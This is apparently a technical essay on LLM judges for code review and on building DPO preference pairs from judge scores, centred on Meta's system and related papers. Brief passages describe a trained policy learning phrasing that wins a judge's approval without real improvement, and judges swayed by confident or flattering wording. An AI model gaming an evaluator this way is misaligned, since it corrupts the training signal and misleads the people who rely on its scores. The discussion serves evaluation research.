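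The most likely explanation is that the two checks counted different things. The first counted reviews, and a review can contain several issues. On Meta's benchmark, the reviewer raised about 1.6 issues per diff. At that rate, changing 3.8% of issues would affect about 6% of reviews, which is just enough if every change was an improvement. The cut-offs may have differed too. If the first check treated scores above 5 as approval, a drop from 6 to 4 would change the verdict in the first check but wouldn't count as a disagreement in the second. The samples may also have differed, since 200 reviews would need to average five issues each to supply 1,000.

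Wong and colleagues also compared average scores for the three tags that beta testers complained about most. The "UseConstant" tag is a request to replace a literal value with a named constant.

| Tag | Untrained Llama | Trained judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 6.28 | 6.01 | −0.27 |
| UseConstant | 5.52 | 5.05 | −0.47 |
| DedupeLogic | 6.58 | 6.35 | −0.23 |

All three averages moved in the direction the testers wanted, but only slightly. Scores within a tag have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.8 points, so each shift is less than a fifth of the normal variation between issues. Even after training, the average documentation remark scored 6, close to the maximum of 7 that the scoring prompt allows for correct remarks about style. The comparison also leaves out the tags that developers liked. If scores for those tags fell by just as much, the judge learned to score more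 harshly in general rather than to recognize what these developers dislike.

### Precision from about three issues

Wong and colleagues also credit their judge for the finished system's precision, the share of its issues that also appear in a benchmark that engineers agreed on. The policy alone had a precision of 13.5%, which rose to 78.2% after the judge and the hand-written rules filtered its output. A version that used the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to find issues and to judge them reached 51.6% with rule-based filtering. They attribute the gap between the two filtered systems to their judge.

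But the filter also removed nearly everything, and the share of the benchmark's issues that the system found fell from 9.3% to 1.2%. The reported figures imply that the benchmark contains about 190 issues, so the filtered system let through roughly three issues per run across some 80 diffs, about two of them in the benchmark. The Claude version let through about 42, about 22 of them in the benchmark. A stricter filter can usually raise precision by letting less through, so these figures don't show which judge is better at telling good issues from bad. They also don't separate the judge's contribution from that of the rules.

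### How other judges compare with developers

Meta's result is close to those of much larger tests. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* tested 13 judges on choices people had made between two model outputs while using coding tools. It used about 500 choices for each of three tasks: completing code in an editor, editing a selected passage on instruction, and answering coding questions in a chat. One of the judges was the Llama model Meta started from, before Meta trained it.

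Each judge compared every pair of outputs twice, once in each order. The researchers calculated two accuracy figures. The first covers only the pairs where the judge picked the same output both times, while the second covers all pairs and appears to count a changed verdict as an error. For comparison, they measured how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the original user's choice.

| Task | Best judge, consistent verdicts | Best judge, all pairs | Llama, consistent verdicts | Llama, all pairs | Human majority |
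|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 68.1% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 46.4% | 83.3% |
| Instructed edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 51.8% | 31.8% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 66.8% | 27.8% | 70.0% |

Even with inconsistent verdicts left out, the best judges were only 6 to 18 points above chance. Llama scored between 52% and 67%, so its 56% on Meta's reviews is not unusual. It scored much lower on all pairs, which suggests that it contradicted itself or gave no valid verdict on about a quarter of the completions and more than half of the chats. Meta avoided this problem by having the judge score issues instead of comparing two reviews.

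Humans did better than the judges on every task, but the size of their lead is uncertain. The human figures rest on 30 examples per task, so each could easily be off by 15 points. The lead also depends on which judge figure is used. For chat, it is 12.4 points over the best judge on all pairs, but only 2.6 points over the best figure for consistent verdicts.

Four of the 13 judges were models fine-tuned for evaluation, and they did not reliably beat general-purpose models. One of them, Skywork Critic, scores 93.3% on RewardBench, a public test for judges, but got only 56.1% of instructed edits right even when its verdict was consistent. A team choosing a starting model therefore can't rely on public rankings. These results don't count against Meta's approach, because nobody had trained these judges on reactions from the developers they were meant to predict.

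The researchers also looked for the reasons behind the disagreements. They drew up a list of qualities, such as clarity and error handling, and had a language model mark which output in each pair was stronger on each one. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weight given to each quality. Eight differed significantly:

- **In code completion**, judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was explicit and clear.
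- **In edits**, they also undervalued clear code.
- **In chat**, they preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred short answers that fitted their specific problem.

In one example, a developer chose a completion that wrote out the starting case of a calculation, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred a shorter version that left it implicit. The researchers suggest that clarity may depend on information the judge isn't given, such as a team's conventions. This is a concern for Meta's system, which mostly reviews readability and maintainability. A judge that isn't given those conventions could learn them only from the developers' feedback.

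### Sensitivity to order and wording

Some of a judge's errors are unrelated to taste. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard tested how easily irrelevant information changes a judge's verdict on code. They used 5,352 pairs in which tests had shown one candidate to be correct and the other wrong. The judges were two small open models and a commercial GPT model.

The order of the solutions alone had a large effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. When comparing two solutions to a programming problem, it picked the correct one 61% of the time if that one came first and 44% if it came second. Adding a note that the first candidate communicated in a confident tone and the second in a hesitant one changed these figures to 93% and 8%. The code stayed the same, so the judge was mostly following the note.

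The GPT model was more accurate, but its accuracy at identifying a correct test case still fell from 77% to 61% after a note described the correct candidate as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia".

When run twice without any note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict both times for only 59% of the programming problems. With the note about tone, this rose to 86%, because the note pushed the model towards the same answer each time. A team that checks only whether its judge is repeatable could therefore mistake a strong bias for reliability.

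These judges were comparing two candidates, and the open ones were far smaller than Meta's, so the figures don't apply directly to Meta's judge. But Meta's scoring prompt presents all the issues in a review as one list, so an issue's place in the list could affect its score. The wording could also affect the score, because the judge reads an explanation written by the policy, whose prompt asks for a polite tone. Wong and colleagues did not test either effect. They could easily do so by shuffling the list or rewording an issue, then checking whether the scores change.

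### The ceiling set by developers' own disagreement

No judge can agree with every thumb, because developers don't all agree with each other. Suppose that an individual's thumb matches the majority view among developers with probability $a$, and the judge matches that view with probability $q$. If their errors are independent, the judge matches the thumb with probability

$$qa + (1-q)(1-a).$$

A judge that always matched the majority view would therefore score only $a$. If developers reviewing code agree with the majority 70% of the time, as the annotators and users did for chat, a measured 62% would mean that the judge matches the majority in 80% of cases. If $a$ is 83%, as for code completion, the same 62% would mean that it does so in only 68%. So Meta's result could reflect a fairly good judge tested on noisy labels or a poor judge tested on cleaner ones.

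To tell these apart, several developers would have to react to the same issues. Meta did something close to this when building its benchmark. At least two engineers checked each diff, and the team discarded any issue they disagreed on. About 80 of 200 diffs made it into the final set. Wong and colleagues don't report a disagreement rate, and the share of dropped diffs isn't one, because some may have been dropped when the engineers agreed in rejecting every issue.

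### Why the judge can't test the model it trained

After training a policy on a judge's scores, a team may be tempted to use the same judge to check for improvement. A judge as weak as Meta's would barely register one. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are good, $t$ the judge's approval rate for good outputs and $f$ its approval rate for bad ones. It will approve a share

$$pt + (1-p)f$$

of all outputs. An accuracy of 62% on a balanced test means that $t - f = 0.24$. If training raises the share of good issues from 50% to 60%, the judge's overall approval rate therefore goes up by only 2.4 points.

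Approval could rise by the same amount without any improvement in the issues. Suppose half the issues are still bad, but the policy has learned a phrasing that makes the judge approve five more of every 100 bad ones. Approval then rises by 2.5 points. This is a real possibility because training on the judge's scores rewards whatever the judge approves of. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the two approval rates when estimating how good a model is, instead of treating the judge's verdicts as true. However, a team would need new human labels to know whether the old rates still hold for a newly trained policy.

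Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *FinRegQA-EU* how far a judge's scores can diverge from a fixed measure. To train a small Llama model to answer questions about European financial regulation, they had three judges score candidate answers from two larger models. They kept 359 pairs on which all three judges agreed and at least one gave the two answers clearly different scores. They made the rejected answers worse by inserting errors such as false citations. They then trained the small model in several ways, including SFT and DPO, and had the same three judges score its answers to 100 new questions.

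As a separate check, a program extracted the legal references from each answer and compared them with those in the regulator's official answer. The score, citation F1, combines the share of the model's references that are correct with the share of the official references that the model included.

| Model | Judges' overall score (1 to 5) | Citation F1 | References per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.96 | 0.245 | Not reported |
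| SFT | 2.28 | 0.181 | 5.1 |
| DPO | 2.09 | 0.229 | 1.6 |

The judges gave the SFT model the highest score and preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 68% of questions. They raised its citation quality score by 0.42 points, more than any other model's, even though its citation F1 was the lowest. The model had learned to cite far more rules, and most of the added references were unsupported. The judges rewarded the longer list even though they were given the official answer.

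Before training, two of the judges, from the Qwen and GLM model families, had agreed well on accuracy but no more often than chance on citation quality, which was a warning sign. The team had chosen judges from different families than the policy because models tend to favour their own writing, but this didn't prevent the problem. Meta's judge and policy come from the same Llama model, so they lack even that protection.

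The fixed measure counts a valid reference as wrong if the official answer doesn't mention it, and DPO's small drop from 0.245 to 0.229 could be noise, since the test had only 100 questions. But SFT's score dropped more, with three times as many references as DPO, and a team that looked only at the judges' scores would have missed this.

### How many human labels a sound test needs

A team that wants to know its judge's accuracy to within 5 points needs about 360 human labels, and to within 3 points about 1,000. Comparing two judges on the same examples can take fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$ in accuracy at the usual 5% threshold, the team needs roughly

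$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{\delta^2}$$

labels, where $d$ is the share of examples that exactly one of the judges gets right. For a difference of six points, this gives about 220 labels if $d$ is 10%, 440 if it is 20% and 650 if it is 30%. If each judge had its own separate examples, each would need over 1,000. Meta's 200 labels might just have been enough, but only if the two models rarely disagreed.

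These labels are hard to spare for a team that has only 1,600 to train on. A model can supply some of them instead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which tests judges of code quality, human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

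A sounder approach is to run the judge on many outputs, then use human labels on a small random sample of them to estimate and correct the judge's errors. The number of human labels this saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, the team needs only $1 - \rho^2$ times as many human labels for the same precision as with human labels alone.

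A judge like Meta's would save very few human labels. If it is right on 62% of good reviews and 62% of bad ones, $\rho$ is 0.24 and $\rho^2$ is about 0.06, so a test that needed 1,000 human labels would still need about 940. To reduce the 1,000 labels to 500, the judge would have to be right about 85% of the time on a balanced set.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For outputs that are either right or wrong, this limit follows from the formula above. Suppose the model is right in a share $b$ of cases, where $b$ is at least one half, and the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than that. If the verdicts are positively correlated with the truth, $\rho^2$ can't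 exceed $1 - 1/(2b)$. The number of labels therefore falls by a factor of at most $2b$, which is never more than 2. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller reductions than the limit allows.

The theorem's condition about accuracy matters, because a judge that is right 95% of the time about a model that is right half the time would have a correlation of 0.9 with the correct labels, and could cut the number of human labels needed to about a fifth. This might happen when a strong model grades a weak one on questions with clear answers. With Meta's system, developers approved of about 60% of what the finished system showed them, and the judge agreed with developers 62% of the time, although on a different sample. Even if the theorem's condition doesn't strictly hold there, the judge's correlation with developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is so low that nearly all the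 evidence about the trained policy would still have to come from developers.

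## How do a judge's scores become preference pairs?

Meta's judge scores each issue separately, but DPO trains on pairs. A short program turns the scores into pairs, and its rules determine which of the judge's assessments the policy can learn.

### Meta's algorithm

Wong and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The SFT policy writes ten reviews of each diff, at a high temperature so that the reviews differ.
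2. The judge reads the diff with one review at a time and scores every issue in that review. An issue that is entirely wrong or empty should get 0.
3. The program takes every two reviews of the same diff and compares each issue in one with each issue in the other.
4. If two issues have the same tag and their scores differ by at least a threshold $\delta$, the program saves them as a preference pair. The issue with the higher score is the chosen output. The program discards all other combinations.

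The published pseudocode tests the absolute score gap between issues $a$ and $b$ but mistakenly always marks $a$ as chosen, even if $b$ scored higher. A team that copied it literally would save many pairs with the chosen and rejected issues swapped. The accompanying text describes a winner and a loser, so Meta's own program presumably labels the pairs correctly.

The team obtained 8,400 pairs from 5,000 diffs, or only about 1.7 per diff. If the policy raised 1.6 issues per review, as it did on Meta's benchmark, ten reviews would contain 16 issues and allow about 115 comparisons between issues from different reviews. The policy chooses from 12 tags, so roughly ten of those comparisons would be between issues with the same tag even if it picked tags at random. Either the threshold $\delta$ was high, or the judge gave similar scores to most issues with the same tag. Wong and colleagues say they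 chose $\delta$ empirically but don't report its value.

The pairs may also come from far fewer than 5,000 diffs. If five reviews of a diff contain a good remark about duplicated logic and the other five contain a bad one, that diff alone supplies 25 pairs.

The team had already used the 5,000 diffs for SFT. Because the policy was trained on colleagues' comments on these diffs, it may review them somewhat better than new code. The pairs would then contain fewer of the mistakes it makes in daily use. The effect may be small, since one pass of SFT at a low learning rate probably led to little memorization of individual diffs. Reusing SFT inputs is also common. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes sampling most DPO prompts from the SFT data.

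### One diff, three reviews, six issues

Suppose the policy writes three reviews of a diff and the judge scores their issues as follows (all the scores are invented):

| Issue | Review | Tag | Remark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | DedupeLogic | Two named files repeat the logic for choosing settings | 7 |
| B | 1 | Documentation | A complete docstring could say more | 2 |
| C | 2 | DedupeLogic | A three-line fetch should become a shared function | 2 |
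| D | 2 | ResourceLeak | A file stays open after an error | 9 |
| E | 3 | DedupeLogic | The settings code looks repetitive | 5 |
| F | 3 | Documentation | A docstring describes a parameter that no longer exists | 6 |

There are 12 combinations of issues from different reviews. Eight have different tags, so the program drops them. With a threshold of 3, it treats the other four like this:

| Combination | Score gap | Result |
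|---|---|---|
| A and C | 5 | Saved, with A chosen |
| B and F | 4 | Saved, with F chosen |
| C and E | 3 | Saved, with E chosen |
| A and E | 2 | Dropped |

A and E make the same point, but A says where the problem is. With a threshold of 2, the program would also save this pair, and the policy could learn from it to be specific. With a threshold of 5, only the pair A and C would remain.

The remark about the file left open got the highest score, but it appears in no pair because no other review contains an issue with the same tag. The policy therefore learns nothing from it.

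### What the rules keep and lose

The same-tag rule teaches the policy to tell a good remark about duplicated logic from a bad one. It can't teach which types of issue developers want to hear about. Suppose the judge has learned that developers dislike documentation remarks and takes a fixed amount $c$ off the score of each one. The score gap between two such remarks is then

$$(s_a - c) - (s_b - c) = s_a - s_b,$$

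which is the gap it would have been without the lesson. Training did lower the average score that Meta's judge gave documentation remarks, but any part of that drop that applies to all of them equally vanishes when the program builds pairs. Only what the judge learned about differences within the tag, such as a dislike of fussing over incomplete docstrings, can reach the policy this way.

The scoring prompt ranks major bugs above style, a ranking that comes from the system's designers, not from the developers' reactions. If the program compared issues with different tags, the open-file issue in the example would beat all four issues from the other two reviews, and DPO would mainly teach the policy to prefer bugs. The same-tag rule keeps most of this ranking out of the pairs, because when two remarks are both about documentation, one is rarely a major bug and the other a matter of style.

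The prompt's scale still affects what the threshold does. Correct style remarks score 3 to 7, so two of them can differ by at most 4 points. With a threshold of 5 or more, every pair of style remarks would include one scored 2 or lower, so the pairs would teach the policy to avoid wrong or worthless remarks. A lower threshold also allows pairs that rank one correct remark above another, but the judge is more likely to have ranked these in the wrong order.

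Two issues with the same tag may also be about different lines. A good review could include both a docstring problem in one function and a less serious one in another, but DPO would still lower the probability of the less serious one relative to the other.

Each saved output is a single issue, so the pairs contain no example of a good complete review. The model can't learn from them that four remarks are too many for a small change. No pair compares making a remark with making none, either. If all the remarks about a diff are bad, the best review is an empty one, but the program can only pair a very bad remark with a slightly less bad one. The data also leaves out any problem that none of the ten reviews mentions.

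Even so, when Wong and colleagues applied DPO to Llama without SFT, the number of issues it raised on their benchmark fell from 138 to 103. They found this surprising and had no good explanation. One possible cause is that every training output stopped after one issue. But the rejected outputs stopped there too, which should have cancelled much of the effect. The version that went through SFT first also raised about as many issues after DPO (131) as before (130). DPO may instead have made Llama less likely to raise weak issues.

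A team could build a second set of pairs from whole reviews to teach the model how long a review should be and what mix of remarks it should contain. It would need a scoring rule other than the average of the issue scores, because adding a useful but slightly weaker remark to a review with one good remark would lower its average.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

A team could also skip the scores and have the judge compare outputs directly, since DPO only uses which output in a pair is preferred. The main drawback is the number of judge calls. Scoring $n$ outputs individually takes $n$ calls, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

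| Method | Calls for ten outputs | Calls for 5,000 diffs |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 10 | 50,000 |
| Every pair, one order | 45 | 225,000 |
| Every pair, both orders | 90 | 450,000 |
| Knockout tournament, one order | 9 | 45,000 |
| Knockout tournament, both orders | 18 | 90,000 |

The two methods also fail differently when outputs are close in quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open models answers that followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions equally well but differed in tone or wordiness. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, 85% to 93% of the scores tied. When the same judges compared two answers and could declare a tie, they did so only 2% to 7% of the time, and otherwise picked a winner even though neither answer followed the instructions better.

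In another test, the researchers took answers that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing their content. This reversed about 35% of paired verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts implied by single scores. For Llama 3.3 70B, the judge closest to Meta's, the figures were 38% and 9%.

A tie is the safer error when building DPO data. If two remarks get the same score, the program makes no pair and the team loses some data, but if a paired judge prefers the more confident of two equally good remarks, the policy trains on that preference. The tests covered formatting rules and general conversation, so the rates could differ for code review. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites work in which text written to fool a judge succeeded more easily against single scores.

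In Meta's method, the judge sees a whole review when it scores each issue, and the two issues in a pair come from different reviews. The same issue could get a 6 beside a poor one and a 4 beside an excellent one, so part of a score gap may be due to the surrounding issues. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that position bias grows stronger when a judge assesses many texts together. Scoring each issue in a separate call would remove both problems, but at 1.6 issues per review, it would take about 16 calls per diff instead of ten.

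### Both orders, cycles and tournaments

A judge may favour whichever output comes first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the outputs the second time. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) does this for search results and treats conflicting verdicts as a tie. For DPO, the team would keep only the pairs where the judge picks the same output both times.

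This filter can discard most of a team's data. In the test against developers' choices, Llama 3.1 70B gave no consistent verdict on more than half of the chats. The filter also leaves in any bias that doesn't depend on order. For example, if a judge favors the more assertive response in either position, the filter keeps that pair.

Paired verdicts can also contradict each other across several outputs. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 7.6% of cases with Llama 3 70B and 10.8% with the 8-billion-parameter version. If all three verdicts become DPO pairs, the three differences in log ratio must add up to zero:

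$$[\rho(A)-\rho(B)] + [\rho(B)-\rho(C)] + [\rho(C)-\rho(A)] = 0.$$

Raising one difference therefore lowers the others. The average loss over the three pairs is smallest when all three differences are zero, which is where the policy started, so the team gains nothing from training on these pairs. Scores given to each response separately can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

A team can check a judge's preferences for cycles without any human labels. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures the share of groups of outputs that contain a cycle or an inconsistent tie, where the judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts how many verdicts would have to change for a judge's preferences to fit a single ranking. A judge can pass both checks and still disagree with developers.

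Knockout tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. Outputs compete in pairs and the winner of each pair goes on to the next round, so ten outputs need only nine comparisons. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses this method to pick one answer from several. A strong answer can be eliminated early if it meets an even stronger one, though the paper found that this is rarely a problem in practice.

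DPO also needs a rejected output, and a tournament identifies a winner but no clear loser, since an output that lost in the opening round may be the second best of the ten. Each match supplies a pair, but later matches are between good outputs that may be nearly equal. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists methods that rank all the candidates instead. The Copeland method counts wins and losses. Elo ratings, known from chess, change after every match, and the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO is based on, can fit a score to each output. Fitted scores would also let a team apply a threshold, as Meta does, although reliable scores usually need more than the tournament's nine matches.

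For a judge like Meta's, trained on critiques of single issues, single scoring seems the better choice. It matches the kind of judgement the developers made, takes less compute and can't produce preference cycles. Its main drawback is that it may miss small differences that a direct comparison would show.

### How large should the gap be?

A wide score gap makes the chosen output more likely to really be better, but it doesn't always make a better training pair. *AIR* (2025) built equal-sized sets of pairs from scores by Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the model Meta trained its judge from. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average results, 1.29 points above those with a gap of 1 and 5.42 points above those with a gap of 4 or more. The paper attributes this to small gaps being too noisy and large gaps making the task too easy.

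*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also advises against the most extreme pairs. With 200 scored answers per prompt, pairs worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the average and the chosen answer scored high. Building pairs this way raised the win rate by about 3 percentage points over the usual method. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of Meta's ten samples would on average be only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst output would seldom be too extreme to use as the rejected answer.

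The LLM-jp-4 team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. It kept a pair only if the gap was at least 2 and the top score was above 6, and it dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The length rule stops the policy from learning that longer is better, and Meta could easily add it. The minimum score would not suit Meta's scale, where "above 6" would leave only the very best style remarks as chosen outputs and *AIR*'s recommended minimum of 8 would leave none.

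Meta's algorithm sets no minimum score for the chosen output, so a remark scored 3 can be chosen over one scored 0. The policy then learns to prefer a weak remark to a wrong one. That preference is correct, but the weak remark is still a poor example of what to write.

### Keeping the strength of a preference

Plain DPO ignores the size of the score gap once a pair has passed the threshold. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the size of the gap by subtracting a margin inside the loss:

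$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)] - \Delta\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f(s_w - s_l).$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets how much the gap between the scores matters. If $\alpha$ is 0, this is plain DPO. Otherwise, the policy must separate the two outputs more when their scores differ more.

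For example, suppose $f$ leaves the score gap unchanged, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$. A pair scored 9 against 2 has a margin of 1.4, and one scored 6 against 5 has a margin of 0.2. At the start of training, their weights in the update are 0.080 and 0.055, whereas plain DPO would give both 0.050. Once $\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]$ has reached 1 for both, the weights are 0.060 and 0.031, so the pair with the larger score gap has about twice the weight of the other.

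Amini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. Among the runs with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and closeness to the original model, the share that used a margin was 100% with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, the share was 100% with 8,000 pairs, 100% with 9,000 and 57% with 10,000. They conclude that margins help most when pairs are few. The toxicity results fit that claim, but the film review results show no such trend.

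In the film review test, an automatic classifier supplied the scores and also defined success, so the gaps were correct by definition. The gaps from a judge like Meta's may be wrong. If the judge scores a bad remark 9 and a good one 2, a margin pushes the policy further toward the bad remark. Margins therefore help only to the extent that wide gaps are more often right than narrow ones.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, instead of from a rating scale. That might suit a judge whose scores bunch around a few values.

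### Margins and developer profiles in *DPO-F+*

*DPO-F+* applies the idea to explanations of how to repair faulty code. It starts with 53 novices' solutions to three programming exercises and expands them to 534 by renaming variables and reformatting. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 then each comment on every program in response to three different prompts, and supply corrected code.

GPT-4 scored the comments from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as conciseness, completeness and whether the developer could act on them directly. The scoring criteria depended on a developer profile. For novices, a concise comment uses simple words and short sentences, while for experienced developers it contains little prose and starts with the code change. A comment counted as accepted if its corrected code passed all the tests and its average score was at least 4.0, and as rejected otherwise. This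 produced 6,284 pairs.

The researchers wrote the profiles themselves, drawing on earlier studies of what developers value. No developer reacted to these comments before training, so the pairs reflect a written theory of what developers prefer, as Meta's rule about bugs and style does.

Because "accepted" and "rejected" carry no strength, the researchers trained a small reward model on the pairs and used the difference between its two rewards as the margin. For CodeLlama 7B, the results were:

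| Measure | Before training | DPO | *DPO-F+* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice exercises: corrected code passes at the first attempt | 8.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Novice exercises: average score on the seven qualities | 3.09 | 3.18 | 3.79 |
| Real GitHub issues resolved, out of 300 | 6 | 15 | 20 |

The test results for the novice exercises are the best evidence here, since they don't depend on a judge. GPT-4 gave the quality scores using the same criteria it had used to build the pairs, so the improvement in those scores is partly a result of the shared criteria. In a separate study, 200 developers also reported greater satisfaction with *DPO-F+*'s comments on novice tasks. The five extra GitHub issues that *DPO-F+* resolved could be luck. Even if it resolved every issue that plain DPO did, a difference of five would just miss significance at the usual 5% level.

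Plain DPO may also have been a weak baseline. After training with it, the model gave the accepted comment the higher probability in only 62% of held-out pairs, up from 59%, while *DPO-F+* reached 88%. Better settings might have narrowed the gap.

It is also unclear why the margin helped. The general form of such losses in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) subtracts the margin, as Amini and colleagues do, but the formula printed in *DPO-F+* adds it. With the numbers from the example above, the printed formula would give starting weights of 0.020 for the clear preference and 0.045 for the slight one. The policy would then learn least from the pairs that the reward model separates most confidently, which is the opposite of what the paper describes. The gains came from concentrating on close cases if the program follows the printed formula, or on clear cases if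 it follows the description. A team that wants to copy the method should check the released code, because a noisy judge's labels are least reliable on close cases.

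## How accurate must the judge be for DPO to learn from it?

DPO can learn from a judge that picks the better of two outputs only slightly more than half the time, provided the judge's mistakes are random. The number of pairs needed rises steeply as the judge's accuracy falls. Extra pairs don't help if the mistakes follow a pattern, because the policy learns the pattern too.

The quantity that matters is the flip rate, the share of preference pairs in which most developers would prefer the rejected response. A judge that chose at random would have a flip rate of 50%.

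### What random flips cost

Suppose 100 pairs, if labelled correctly, would all train the policy to prefer remarks that name the duplicated files over vague ones. With a flip rate of 30%, 70 pairs push the policy towards this preference and 30 push it away. DPO weights every pair equally at the start of training, so the net push equals that of 40 correct pairs.

In general, let $T$ be +1 if developers prefer output A and −1 if they prefer output B, and let $Y$ be the judge's label for the same pair. If the judge flips a random share $\varepsilon$ of labels, the average label is

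$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T] = (1-\varepsilon)\,T + \varepsilon\,(-T) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,T.$$

Random flips therefore multiply the signal by $1-2\varepsilon$, but they don't shrink the chance variation, which comes from the flips and from differences between the pairs. Over $n$ pairs, the signal adds up to about $n(1-2\varepsilon)$ and the chance variation grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so their ratio is proportional to $\sqrt{n}\,(1-2\varepsilon)$. To match the ratio perfect labels would give, a team needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

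### From single issues to pairs

Meta's judge agreed with 62% of developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is accuracy on single items, so converting it into a flip rate requires assumptions. As an illustration, the following calculation assumes that the scores of valid and invalid issues follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that 62% is the judge's accuracy at telling them apart with a cut-off halfway between the two averages.

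Under these assumptions, the averages lie $d = 2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.62) \approx 0.61$ standard deviations apart, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a pair of one valid and one invalid issue, the difference between the two scores has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The valid issue gets the higher score with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(d/\sqrt{2}\right) = \Phi(0.43) \approx 0.67.$$

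The judge does better on such pairs than on single issues because both scores carry evidence. The flip rate is still one third, so the team needs about nine times as many pairs as with perfect labels. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Accuracy on single issues | Accuracy on pairs | Signal left, $1-2\varepsilon$ | Pairs needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
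| 55% | 57% | 0.14 | 50 times |
| 56% | 58% | 0.17 | 35 times |
| 62% | 67% | 0.33 | 9 times |
| 69% | 76% | 0.52 | 3.7 times |
| 80% | 88% | 0.77 | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 97% | 0.93 | 1.2 times |

When a judge's accuracy is near 50%, a small improvement greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. The untrained Llama scored 56% on Meta's test, so if the six-point gain from training is real, it cut that number to about a quarter.

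But the 62% is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about 55% to 69%. At the low end, DPO would need 50 times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels, and at the high end, fewer than 4 times as many. If the judge actually matches the majority view in 80% of cases and noisy thumbs ratings obscure this, DPO would need only 1.7 times as many. If it needs nine times as many, Meta's 8,400 pairs would carry about as much information as 940 perfectly labelled ones, and less if many of them came from the same few diffs.

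The calculation also covers only mixed pairs, which have one valid and one invalid issue. If both issues are valid or both are invalid, validity doesn't determine which should rank higher. When half of all issues are valid, half of random pairs are unmixed, and DPO still trains on them. These pairs add noise but no signal about validity, so the average signal per pair halves and the number of pairs needed quadruples, to about 36 times as many as with perfectly labelled mixed pairs.

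Such pairs could still teach the policy other things, such as which of two correct remarks is more useful. But a thumbs-up on both remarks doesn't show which one developers would rather read, so Meta's test provides little evidence of how accurately the judge compares them.

### What a wider score gap buys

A team can lower the flip rate by training only on pairs with a wide score gap, as Meta does. In the same illustration, suppose the team keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least two standard deviations. The valid issue scores higher by that much in 16.3% of mixed pairs and lower by that much in 3.2%. The team therefore keeps about 20% of mixed pairs, and 83% of those are ranked correctly.

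Multiplying the number of pairs by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ shows how many perfectly labelled pairs a set is worth. For a pool of 1,000 mixed pairs, the results are:

| What the team does | Pairs it trains on | Accuracy | Worth in perfect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every pair equally | 1,000 | 67% | 112 |
| Keeps gaps of two standard deviations or more | 195 | 83% | 87 |
| Uses every pair, weighted by reliability | 1,000 | 67% | 159 |

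The threshold makes each remaining pair about four times as informative but reduces the total information by a fifth. It suits a team that can cheaply generate and score more outputs, since scoring about five times as many would refill the training set with better pairs. With a fixed pool of outputs, the threshold is less useful because even the discarded pairs are ranked correctly more often than not.

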